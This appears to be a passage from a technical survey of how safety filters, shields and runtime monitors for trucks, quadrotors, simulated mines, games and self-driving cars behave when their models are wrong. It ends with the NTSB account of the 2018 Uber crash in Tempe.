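The researchers kept the three-variable model instead of modelling the engine and brakes in more detail. They treated the lag as a disturbance of at most δ = 4.5, slightly above the largest value they had measured, and tightened the barrier condition using input-to-state safety. The tighter condition requires extra braking of |a|/ε, where a is the effect of one unit of acceleration on h. At 16 metres per second, |a| is about 1.6.

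With a constant ε of 0.8, the filter requires about 2 metres per second squared of extra braking at every distance. According to the model, the truck can hold a steady 16 metres per second only if it stays about 53 metres behind the lead vehicle. In the tests it settled at about 50 metres, twice the ordinary controller's target of 25 metres.

Alan and colleagues therefore also tried letting ε grow with distance, using ε = ε₀e^(λh). With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the extra braking is about 3.2 metres per second squared at h = 0, but less than 0.1 at h = 10. They tested nine settings three times each. The table orders the settings by how much they lengthened the following distance. All distances are in metres.

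| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance | Lowest h measured | Formal lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 |

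Five of the nine settings kept h above zero. All five added at least 4.3 metres to the following distance, and the four that failed added at most 3.5. A gap about a sixth longer than intended was enough to keep h above zero in this manoeuvre. The failures were also small, since a stopped truck with h = −1.27 would still be 73 centimetres from the vehicle ahead.

The formal bounds predict these results poorly, and Alan and colleagues call the guarantees for constant ε "nearly meaningless". The setting with the tightest bound, −3.80 metres, had the lowest measured h, while a setting with a bound of −202.50 metres passed. At the speeds the design allows, ρ is at most 36 metres, so a bound of −40.5 metres does not rule out the truck hitting a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. Yet the truck kept the most distance with that setting.

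Letting ε grow with distance gives much tighter bounds for nearly the same behaviour. The settings with bounds of −202.50 and −7.01 metres produced almost identical runs. But even the tightest bound in the table does not rule out contact at walking pace with a stopped vehicle.

The bounds also depend on δ, which was measured in the failed runs. That is a sensible way to measure an unknown lag, but the value of 4.5 is not fixed for the truck. The disturbance depends on the filter's commands, as did the delayed force that Seiler and colleagues simulated, and the redesigned filter issues different commands. A trailer or wet brakes could also change δ.

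### Wind outside the assumed range

Engineers can also check, while the machine is running, whether a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) did this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* with quadrotors learning to fly up and down. Their filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe set by treating the flight as a game between the controller and the worst disturbance within an assumed range. As with a barrier function, the learning program has free control inside the safe set and the filter takes over at its edge.

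The safety filter was designed to keep a quadrotor from hitting the floor or a ceiling 2.8 metres up. Its model tracked altitude and vertical speed, and a single term, d, covered all vertical acceleration not due to thrust or gravity. In an early test, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and went into free fall. The filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about a minute of such interventions, the learning program could roughly follow its target heights, one of which was only 10 centimetres up. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, notes that the quadrotor never crashed even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

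That test assumed that d stayed within 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. In another flight, the system estimated the range of d from its own data. The first estimate used only ten seconds of flight data and was too narrow, so the computed safe set was too large. A monitor continuously estimated the probability that the true d lay within the assumed range. When that probability fell below a threshold, the filter took over, even if the quadrotor was well inside the computed safe set. This repeatedly kept the quadrotor from hitting the ground until twenty seconds of data had produced a better estimate.

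The harder test used a lighter quadrotor and assumed that the model's error would stay within 2 metres per second squared in either direction, a range that easily covered the errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan. The fan stood on the ground, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. It blew mostly sideways, and the quadrotor had to use some of its thrust to stay level and in place, which appeared in the vertical model as an unexplained force. If that force exceeds the assumed range, the quadrotor needs more room to stop a descent than the filter expects, like the car on the low-friction patch.

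The quadrotor detected the inconsistency and retreated upwards when the monitor was on, but the same filter let it hit the ground when the monitor was off. The system had no information about the fans, but they affected d, which was in the model and which the quadrotor could measure. The system still used the old model to choose the direction of retreat. Climbing was a good choice here partly because the air was calmer higher up.

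*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) points out that, in strong wind, the original system withdrew to a smaller part of its old safe set instead of recomputing the set. This was fast but overly conservative. The paper describes a quicker way to update the safe set in flight and tests it in simulation, with wind that varies with altitude.

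### Barriers that learn in flight

Barrier functions can be adapted in a similar way. A robust barrier function enforces its condition for the worst disturbance within some bound. This is safe if the bound is right, but it can keep the machine far from where it needs to go. An adaptive barrier function estimates the disturbance from recent data and compensates for it. Older adaptive designs assume that the disturbance is a known pattern multiplied by constants that the controller estimates, so no choice of constants fits a disturbance that follows a different pattern.

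In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) replace the assumed pattern with a small neural network that keeps training during the flight. A separate program compares the network's predictions with measurements from about the last second and uses conformal prediction to estimate how large the error might be. The filter then satisfies the barrier condition for every disturbance within that error of the prediction. As the network improves, the error shrinks and the machine can fly closer to obstacles.

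In the test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles for 150 seconds while three box fans blew air at 7.6 metres per second. The filter had to keep the quadrotor at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The results are averages over five flights.

| Filter | Time with h below zero | Lowest h | Average distance from obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
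| Older adaptive, two versions | 53% | −0.11 and −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Neural, learning after about 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | −0.23 | 0.18 |
| Neural, learning after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Neural, trained beforehand on one flight | 0.41% | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Neural, trained beforehand on two flights | 1.38% | −0.05 | 0.12 |

The neural filters spent much less of the flight too close to an obstacle than the older adaptive ones, which were too close for more than half of it. But the neural version that began learning earliest came closest to an obstacle, about 12 centimetres inside the one-metre limit, compared with 6 to 7 centimetres for the older designs. Waiting for more data before learning began largely fixed this.

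The robust filter had the fewest violations, but with it the vehicle flew roughly 10 to 15 centimetres further out on average. That extra distance matters little in an open room but could make a path through a narrow corridor impassable. This is the main argument for learning the disturbance.

None of the neural filters let h fall below zero in simulation, but all four did on the real quadrotor. Pan and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the approach "guarantees safety at all time". They prove only that it is safe with a chosen probability, if the disturbance and the trajectory change no faster than certain limits. They set that probability to 90 percent for the flights, so a few violations do not contradict the theory.

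The flights did not quite test that theory either, because they used the narrower of two error intervals that Pan and colleagues derive. The wider interval has a full proof, while the narrower one is valid only if the disturbance can be estimated well from noisy measurements. In simulations with one obstacle, the filter that learned online stayed an average of 1.1 to 2.6 metres away with the wider interval and 0.16 to 0.36 metres away with the narrower one. As with the truck, the settings that performed well were not the ones with the strongest formal backing.

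Learning also takes time, and Pan and colleagues report that training delays caused a 2025 adaptive controller, developed largely by the same group, to violate safety. A gust that ends before the network has retrained is dangerous unless the error interval already covers it.

### A filter with the wrong friction

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter can help even when its model is wrong. The test ran only in simulation, with a small racing car on a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide, and the paper lists the transfer to hardware as an open problem. The filter learns the car's dynamics, an ordinary controller and the barrier function from data. Learning the barrier function is attractive because designing one by hand takes what Dawson and colleagues call "a good deal of intuition and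 luck".

Vamsi and colleagues used the learned dynamics to simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres from each state, and labelled the state safe if at least one avoided a collision. These simulations matter more at higher speeds, because more of the states outside an obstacle are unsafe. The share was 0.3 percent below 1 metre per second and 4.4 percent above 4 metres per second.

The training data used a friction coefficient of 1.0. Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the friction of the simulated track without retraining, and tested the car on 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second. An episode counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

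| Real friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The planner also used the wrong friction, and the error affected the planner more than the filter. One likely reason is that the filter was designed to keep sideways acceleration below 80 percent of the assumed grip. That limit is still achievable when the real grip is 85 percent of the assumed value, but not when it is 70 percent, which is where the one unsafe episode occurred. The filter also had to relax its barrier condition about six to nine times as often as with the correct friction, though on no more than 1.4 percent of steps.

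The test used only sixteen layouts, and even the difference between 7 and 1 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Still, the result is good evidence that a filter can be useful despite some error in its model. The decision to install a filter should depend on how it compares with the unfiltered machine, which may rely on the same false assumption with less margin.

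In the same paper, Vamsi and colleagues also tested a filter that made the simulated car much less safe. It used a conventional barrier function written for a simpler vehicle model, which leaves out the car's tyre slip and motor lag. With the correct friction and 200 layouts, the planner alone was unsafe in 1 episode at 3.5 metres per second and in 12 at 4.0. Adding the conventional filter raised these counts to 58 and 70, whereas adding the learned filter reduced both to zero.

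The learned filter can also fail. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, and more steering no longer has the effect the filter relies on. The calculated effect of steering on the wall's barrier function changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

A filter with a flawed model can be harmless or harmful. The wrong friction changed one number by up to 30 percent, and the filter had some margin for that. The conventional filter's equations for how the car responds to its controls were wrong, so it intervened often and with the wrong commands.

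### Hazards nobody staged

In all three hardware experiments, the unexpected effect appeared as an acceleration, and the model already included acceleration. The engineers could therefore measure the error, bound it and check whether the repair worked. They needed hardware to do this, because the truck's original simulation could not have revealed the lag, and simulations of the neural filters did not show the violations that occurred in flight.

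Three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The true rate is probably much lower because the truck's runs were so similar, but they all repeated a single recorded stop. In the larger simulated test, zero failures in 200 layouts puts the rate below about 1.5 percent, but only for layouts from the same generator, at the same speed and friction.

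More runs would not fill the gaps in the hazard model. The truck received the lead vehicle's motion as data, so it did not have to recognise a vehicle on the road. Motion-capture cameras around the room supplied the quadrotors' positions. The listed hazards were a vehicle ahead, a floor and a ceiling, and two obstacles at known positions, and the experimenters added no others.

Suppose a cyclist had moved into the gap between the truck and the lead vehicle. The truck calculates D from the lead vehicle's reported position, so the cyclist would not change D, v, v_L or h. The truck could hit the cyclist while its log showed a safe following distance. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration, which exposed the lag, would also look normal until the impact.

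Engineers could usefully stage this case with a dummy, but they would have to think of the cyclist first, and they could then add the cyclist to the hazard model too. Track tests can also reveal problems by accident, as they did with the lag, but only if the problem affects something the engineers measure or happen to notice.

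## Simulated tests of shields and monitors with a wrong model

In a simulator, researchers can make a model wrong by a chosen amount and repeat the run thousands of times without damaging anything. A wrong model can cause three kinds of failure. In a violation, the filter lets the machine break its safety rule. In needless blocking, the filter refuses a safe action. In a deadlock, the filter leaves no permitted action, as in the mine when methane and high water occur together. Designers can often reduce violations by accepting more needless blocking, so a count of violations alone is a poor measure of a filter.

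### Repairing the specification during a run

Georgescu and colleagues tried to resolve the mine's deadlock with a system that rewrites the specification when an assumption fails. It works in four steps:

1. A checker compares each observation with the assumptions. If one fails, the system pauses the machine and passes a record of the run to a repair program.
2. The repair program loosens the assumptions until they allow that record. The simplest way is to delete the one that failed.
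3. A synthesis program tests whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield and the run resumes.
4. If not, the synthesis program produces an example of how the environment could force a violation. The repair program weakens the guarantees until the example no longer counts as one, and repeats this until a controller exists.

In the mine, the repair program deletes the assumption that methane and high water never coincide, so one of the two guarantees has to be weakened. Weakening either one would make the specification achievable. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping rule because they consider it highly dangerous to pump in methane. The new rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. The choice of which guarantee to weaken therefore still depends on a human judgement about the two harms.

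A learning program trained for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then ran in one where the assumption sometimes failed. Electricity prices varied, so the program could save money by pumping when electricity was cheap. In the table, success means the pump kept the repaired guarantees. The reward is negative because it counts costs, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
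|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed strategy, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning program, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning program, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning program, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield enforced both guarantees whenever it could, but in a deadlock it allowed every action. Its failures therefore came from deadlocks, which the proof does not cover. The self-repairing shield avoided these failures with almost no overhead.

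However, the perfect score is measured against the weakened guarantees, which allow the water to reach its maximum level. While methane is present, the repaired shield leaves the pump off and the water can keep rising. In this simulation, methane lasts four steps on average, and at full inflow the water rises from the high mark to the maximum in four steps.

Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that high water always clears eventually. The system can meet it only if methane keeps disappearing for at least two steps at a time, so they added that as an assumption. No finite record can refute this assumption, because methane that has lasted for a thousand steps might still clear at the next one. The checker can warn operators after a long wait, but the warning does not immediately trigger a repair.

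A repair also begins only after something unexpected has happened. That was early enough in the simulated mine, because the guarantees concern the next step and the simulator pauses during the repair, but a real mine would continue to fill. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the repair loop could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The specification requires that the oxygen never runs out and that the submarine eventually reaches the divers. The original model assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the altered game, it uses two per step once its supply has fallen from 64 units to 48.

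Two fixed shields based on the original model failed in at least 99 percent of the altered games. The self-repairing shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in all of them and scored 59 on average. A shield computed in advance from the correct model scored 76, but each had only five training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The submarine also never ran out of oxygen under two learning methods that penalise violations instead of blocking actions, but these methods led to such cautious play that they scored only 20 and 22.

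Repair again involved a tradeoff. In one logged repair, the system deleted two of the guarantees about rescuing divers because the submarine could no longer keep them without risking its oxygen. The success rate stays at 100 percent because it counts only oxygen.

### Preparing several models in advance

Engineers who expect their model to be wrong can prepare alternatives before the run. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a set of candidate models. For example, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side. Each candidate comes with a proof that a certain controller is safe if the candidate is correct. A program derives two checks from each proof. One determines which actions are safe under the candidate, and the other tests whether the latest movement fits it.

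At every step, the system discards the candidates that the latest movement contradicts, then permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. The restrictions start out strict and loosen as the set of candidates shrinks. In one variant, the system favours safe actions whose results would help to tell the candidates apart.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the original candidate models is accurate. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every permitted action is safe under it. In a simulated test of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. The system had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that Fulton and Platzer used for comparison had 204.

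The theorem applies only if the set of candidate models includes an accurate one. If observations contradict every candidate, the set becomes empty. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining candidate, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. The system would then stop restricting the car, just as a shield stops restricting a machine after its abstraction fails. Engineers could add an emergency stop for this case, but they would need a model to establish that stopping is safe.

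A deadlock can also occur. For example, braking is unsafe if one candidate includes a truck close behind that cannot stop in time, and driving on is unsafe if another includes an obstacle ahead. Fulton and Platzer exclude such cases by assuming that at least one action is always safe under every remaining candidate.

A finite set is also a crude way to represent a quantity such as braking strength. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges instead. In one example, a train has to stop before a given point. If the computer commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield starts with wide bounds on both and narrows them as the train measures its own acceleration. It relies only on the braking it can guarantee, which is the lower bound on θ times the strongest braking command,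 minus the upper bound on φ.

Suppose the strongest braking command is 1 metre per second squared, θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking is then 0.5 metres per second squared, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 and the stopping distance falls to about 235 metres.

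This is a good remedy for needless blocking, but in this example the bounds can only tighten. Feng and colleagues require that any state counted as safe still counts as safe after the shield learns more. That is reasonable if the strength of the train's brakes is unknown but constant. If the brakes fade on a long descent, the shield would keep relying on a bound that is no longer true.

### Building a shield from experience

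Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build a shield for a machine that engineers have no model of. They record every action and its result during training, fit a finite automaton to the record to serve as the model, and recompute the shield regularly as the record grows. The fitting program merges situations that have led to similar results so far, so the shield can block some dangerous actions before the machine has tried them.

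The designers have to decide how to treat an action that does not appear in the record. If the shield blocks it, the learning program cannot explore. Waga and colleagues treat it as safe, so the shield may not be able to block a new kind of accident until the machine has caused it once. They prove that the shield is safe once the automaton matches the real environment, but the automaton does not match it early in training.

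Merging causes the opposite error. Two situations may look alike only because the record is short, and the shield then blocks a useful action in one because of an accident in the other. To limit this, the researchers merge two situations only if a long enough sequence of events has had the same results in both.

The method was tested on seven simulated tasks, with 30 controllers trained for each. In a car-racing game, the shield cut the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77 percent compared with training without one. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid the walls and a second robot that moved at random, the number fell by only about 20 percent, from about 6,996 to 5,623.

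Results for the trained controllers also varied. In a taxi game, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57 to 100 percent. In the grid world, it fell from 80 to 73 percent, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration there. If so, needless blocking during training led to more violations afterwards, because the robot had less chance to learn how to avoid them.

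### Dangers that a camera does not record

In the systems above, engineers chose the quantities the shield tracks, such as the water level or the submarine's depth. Some newer filters instead learn what to track from camera images. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A learned world model predicts how the latent state will change after each action, and a classifier estimates which latent states are unsafe.

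*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes an early version, which samples several predicted futures and rejects an action if too many of them contain a violation. The researchers acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee of a conventional shield. A barely trained world model may label every state unsafe, which stops the machine from gathering the data that would correct the error. The researchers therefore leave the shield off at the start of training. If no action looks safe later, the machine takes a random one.

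These filters can work well when their training data cover the danger. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an image-based filter kept a simulated robot safe for 240 of 250 starting states from which an exact controller could guarantee safety. A filter that received the robot's true state did so for 246.

The results are worse where training data are missing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model whose training images never showed the robot entering one failure region. When the robot approached that region, the model predicted that it would reappear in a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions lets the robot continue. It can also miss failures that were in the training data, because the model may predict an escape before the robot reaches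 them.

More images would not help if the camera cannot record the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. In 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera always lifted the pan in time. With only the ordinary camera, the wax overheated in 85 percent of trials.

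The designers knew about the hazard and had used the thermal camera to label overheated wax in the training data, so the classifier had examples of it. But ordinary camera images did not show the temperature well enough. In one sequence, the model that used only these images wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat even though the robot lifted the pan. Such a model gives a filter little basis for choosing to lift the pan.

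A standard accuracy test would have partly concealed the problem because most of the images were safe. A simple classifier that used only the ordinary images labelled 87 percent of them correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much each type of image reduces uncertainty about whether the wax has overheated. The ordinary images removed about 22 percent of that uncertainty and the thermal images about 80 percent.

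In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

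Kim and colleagues found that training with the extra sensor, a thermal camera, helped even when the robot later ran with only the ordinary camera, though it also made the robot more cautious. This approach requires designers to know in advance which quantity matters, in this case temperature, and to be able to measure it during training.

When an encoder does not fully separate safe situations from unsafe ones, a filter that blocks every unsafe situation must also block some safe ones, and the minimum share can be measured. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort recorded pairs of latent state and action into groups of similar pairs. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safe pairs fall into groups that also contain at least one unsafe pair. A filter that makes a single decision for each group can reject all the unsafe pairs only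 by rejecting those 300 safe ones too, so it needlessly blocks at least 30 percent of the safe pairs, however well it is tuned.

A more detailed classifier may separate pairs within a group, but no classifier can separate two situations that have the same latent state and action. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three designs at the same permitted rate of missed dangers. The design that added a second encoder, trained only to predict safety, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A second encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, but not anything the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

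### Monitors that measure the wrong thing

A monitor can measure its chosen quantity correctly and still miss the failure that matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a simulated car that has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on limited fuel. Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste fuel, often without risk of a collision. They ran each method 108 times. Detection is the rate at which a method recognised that the mission was in trouble, and the last two columns are averages per run.

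| Method | Mission success | Detection | Restricted-zone violations | Fallback actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Checks mission rules at the present moment | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.33 |
| Predicts driving risk | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 2.76 |
| Collision-avoidance program (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 49.63 |
| Simplex monitor for driving risk | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
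| Predicts driving risk and mission progress | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.43 |

The three methods that considered only driving risk detected none of the mission faults because they had no variable for checkpoints, zones or fuel. Their success rates were about the same as with no monitor. The monitor in the second row had the right variables and detected many faults, but it acted only after a rule was broken, which was usually too late to save the mission.

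Even with the best monitor, the mission failed in 30 runs. The monitor triggered the fallback in all 30, but slowing down and keeping to the lane did not prevent the failure, so a better fallback would help more here than better detection. Twenty-four of these runs involved a failure of ordinary driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic.

Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the monitor needlessly blocked commands in runs without faults. It rejected 8 percent of harmless commands when it looked four steps ahead, and between 1 and 11 percent with other horizons. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs, so the differences between horizons may be due to chance.

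Even monitors designed to predict collisions have trouble doing so. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested several on Baidu's Apollo driving software in two simulated scenarios: a highway where other cars cut in, and an intersection where the car had to cross or turn through traffic without a protected signal. A frame counted as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. The researchers set each monitor to raise false alarms on about 5 percent of safe frames, or about 1 percent in a stricter test. The table shows the percentage of unsafe frames that each monitor flagged.

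| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 31.8 | 10.8 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6 | 8.3 | 52.5 | 23.5 |
| EvoEye, before retraining | 47.0 | 17.6 | 76.3 | 54.3 |
| EvoEye, after retraining | 53.9 | 22.0 | 77.6 | 55.8 |

The first two monitors apply fixed formulas to the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Just before another car cuts in, those positions and speeds may look the same as in harmless traffic. The formulas also use Apollo's estimates of where the other vehicles are, so Apollo's perception errors affect the monitors too.

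SelfOracle is an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that looks for inputs unlike those in its training data. A neural network compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and a large reconstruction error is a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. Such detectors are appealing for handling omitted hazards because nobody has to list the hazards first, but they can flag harmless scenes that are unfamiliar and miss familiar ones that end in a crash. At the 5 percent setting, SelfOracle missed more than two-thirds of the unsafe frames on the highway and almost half at the intersection.

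When a single flagged frame counted as a warning, SelfOracle detected 97.3 percent of the highway collisions, compared with 81.3 percent for EvoEye before retraining. But a highway run averages about 550 frames, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate means more than two dozen false alarms in a typical safe run. When Cheng and colleagues required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle's detection rate fell to 12.0 percent and EvoEye's to 34.7 percent.

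EvoEye combines signals from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control programs. It learned from labelled collisions in the same two scenarios it was tested on, an advantage the fixed formulas did not have. A search program then looked for simulated situations where the monitor was wrong and retrained it on them. This improved detection on the highway but made little difference at the intersection, where the monitor was already much better. All retraining takes place in simulation before deployment, so EvoEye does not adapt to a new hazard on the road.

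### Surprises the experimenters chose

The outcomes sort roughly as follows.

| Test | What was wrong or missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mine pump, fixed shield | methane together with high water | deadlock, then violation |
| Seaquest, fixed shield | faster oxygen loss | violation |
| Grid world, learned shield | behaviour not yet in the record | violation, probably with needless blocking |
| Hot wax, ordinary camera | temperature | violation |
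| Navigation, mixed latent states | details lost in the encoder | needless blocking |
| Mission, driving-risk monitors | checkpoints, zones and fuel | violation of the mission's rules |

Deadlocks are rare in these results partly because a running machine has to do something even when its shield finds no safe action. In that case, the fixed shield in the mine let any action through, and the shield that He and colleagues built picks one at random. Under either rule, a deadlock can lead to a violation, and a table of results may then record only the violation.

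In most of these tests, the researchers also chose the surprise, and their choice strongly affected how well the remedy worked. In the Seaquest test, for example, the submarine can dive to a depth of 92 and rises 4 units per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. The rate doubled when the submarine had 48 units left, so it could still surface from any depth. If the rate had doubled at 30 units with the submarine at the bottom, a position the original shield allows, no repair could have saved it.

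The simulated surprises were also ones that the remedies could already represent. The submarine's specification had a variable for oxygen, and the cruise-control system's candidates included the true factor. The faults in the driving missions concerned checkpoints, zones and fuel, all of which the successful monitor checked. These are fair tests of whether a remedy works on the problem it was designed for, but they don't measure how often a deployed machine will meet a different problem.

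A simulator is itself a model of the world and contains only the hazards its programmers included. In these two simulators, the mine's pump cannot overheat and the submarine's hull cannot leak.

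## Two investigated robotaxi and test-car crashes

Programmers can choose the hazards a car meets in a simulator but not on a public road. Two crashes on American roads are unusually well documented. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco, in October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars recorded what their software detected and did, so investigators could work out which assumptions had failed and when.

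### The Tempe timeline

The Tempe car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. It drove itself around a route the company had mapped beforehand, while the operator, an employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Most of what is publicly known about the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

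At 9:58 p.m., the car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour. The road was dry and had working street lights. The woman was crossing from the left, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The radar first detected her from about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
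|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stays still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

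At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, having slowed to that speed only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that she walked roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, a brisk pace of about 5 feet per second. A straight line through two or three of her positions would have shown that she and the car were going to reach the right-hand lane at about the same time. The sensors supplied those positions, but the software did not use them to project her path this way.

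### Three assumptions that combined

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

The software assigned pedestrians no such goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman in Tempe as one. The NTSB said the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

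The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Each time the software reclassified the woman from a vehicle to an unknown object or a bicycle, it could not determine how fast she was walking or in which direction.

Finally, the software gave objects in the class "other" no goal. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

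Under these rules, the software could almost never predict her path correctly. Just after her class changed, it usually predicted that she would stand still. When a class lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software again had a short history, but it combined this history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

Erasing the object's history also removed evidence that the model was wrong. A monitor that compared predictions with measurements could have detected that an object predicted to stand still kept appearing several feet further to the right, just as it could detect a water tank filling faster than its model allows. Here, every reclassification restarted the comparison. The repeated reclassifications were also a sign that the software could not reliably identify the object, and a cautious design could have slowed the car for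 that reason alone.

### A hazard the company knew about

Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but the software's model did not include this hazard. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. At the crash site, a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

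Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, which is too few runs to rule out rare events. Even if all the runs were comparable, 50,000 without a pedestrian death would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a death as often as once in every 17,000 runs. Operators could also hide the gap by braking for jaywalkers. There would then be no crash to investigate, and someone would have to review the takeover to notice the software's failure.

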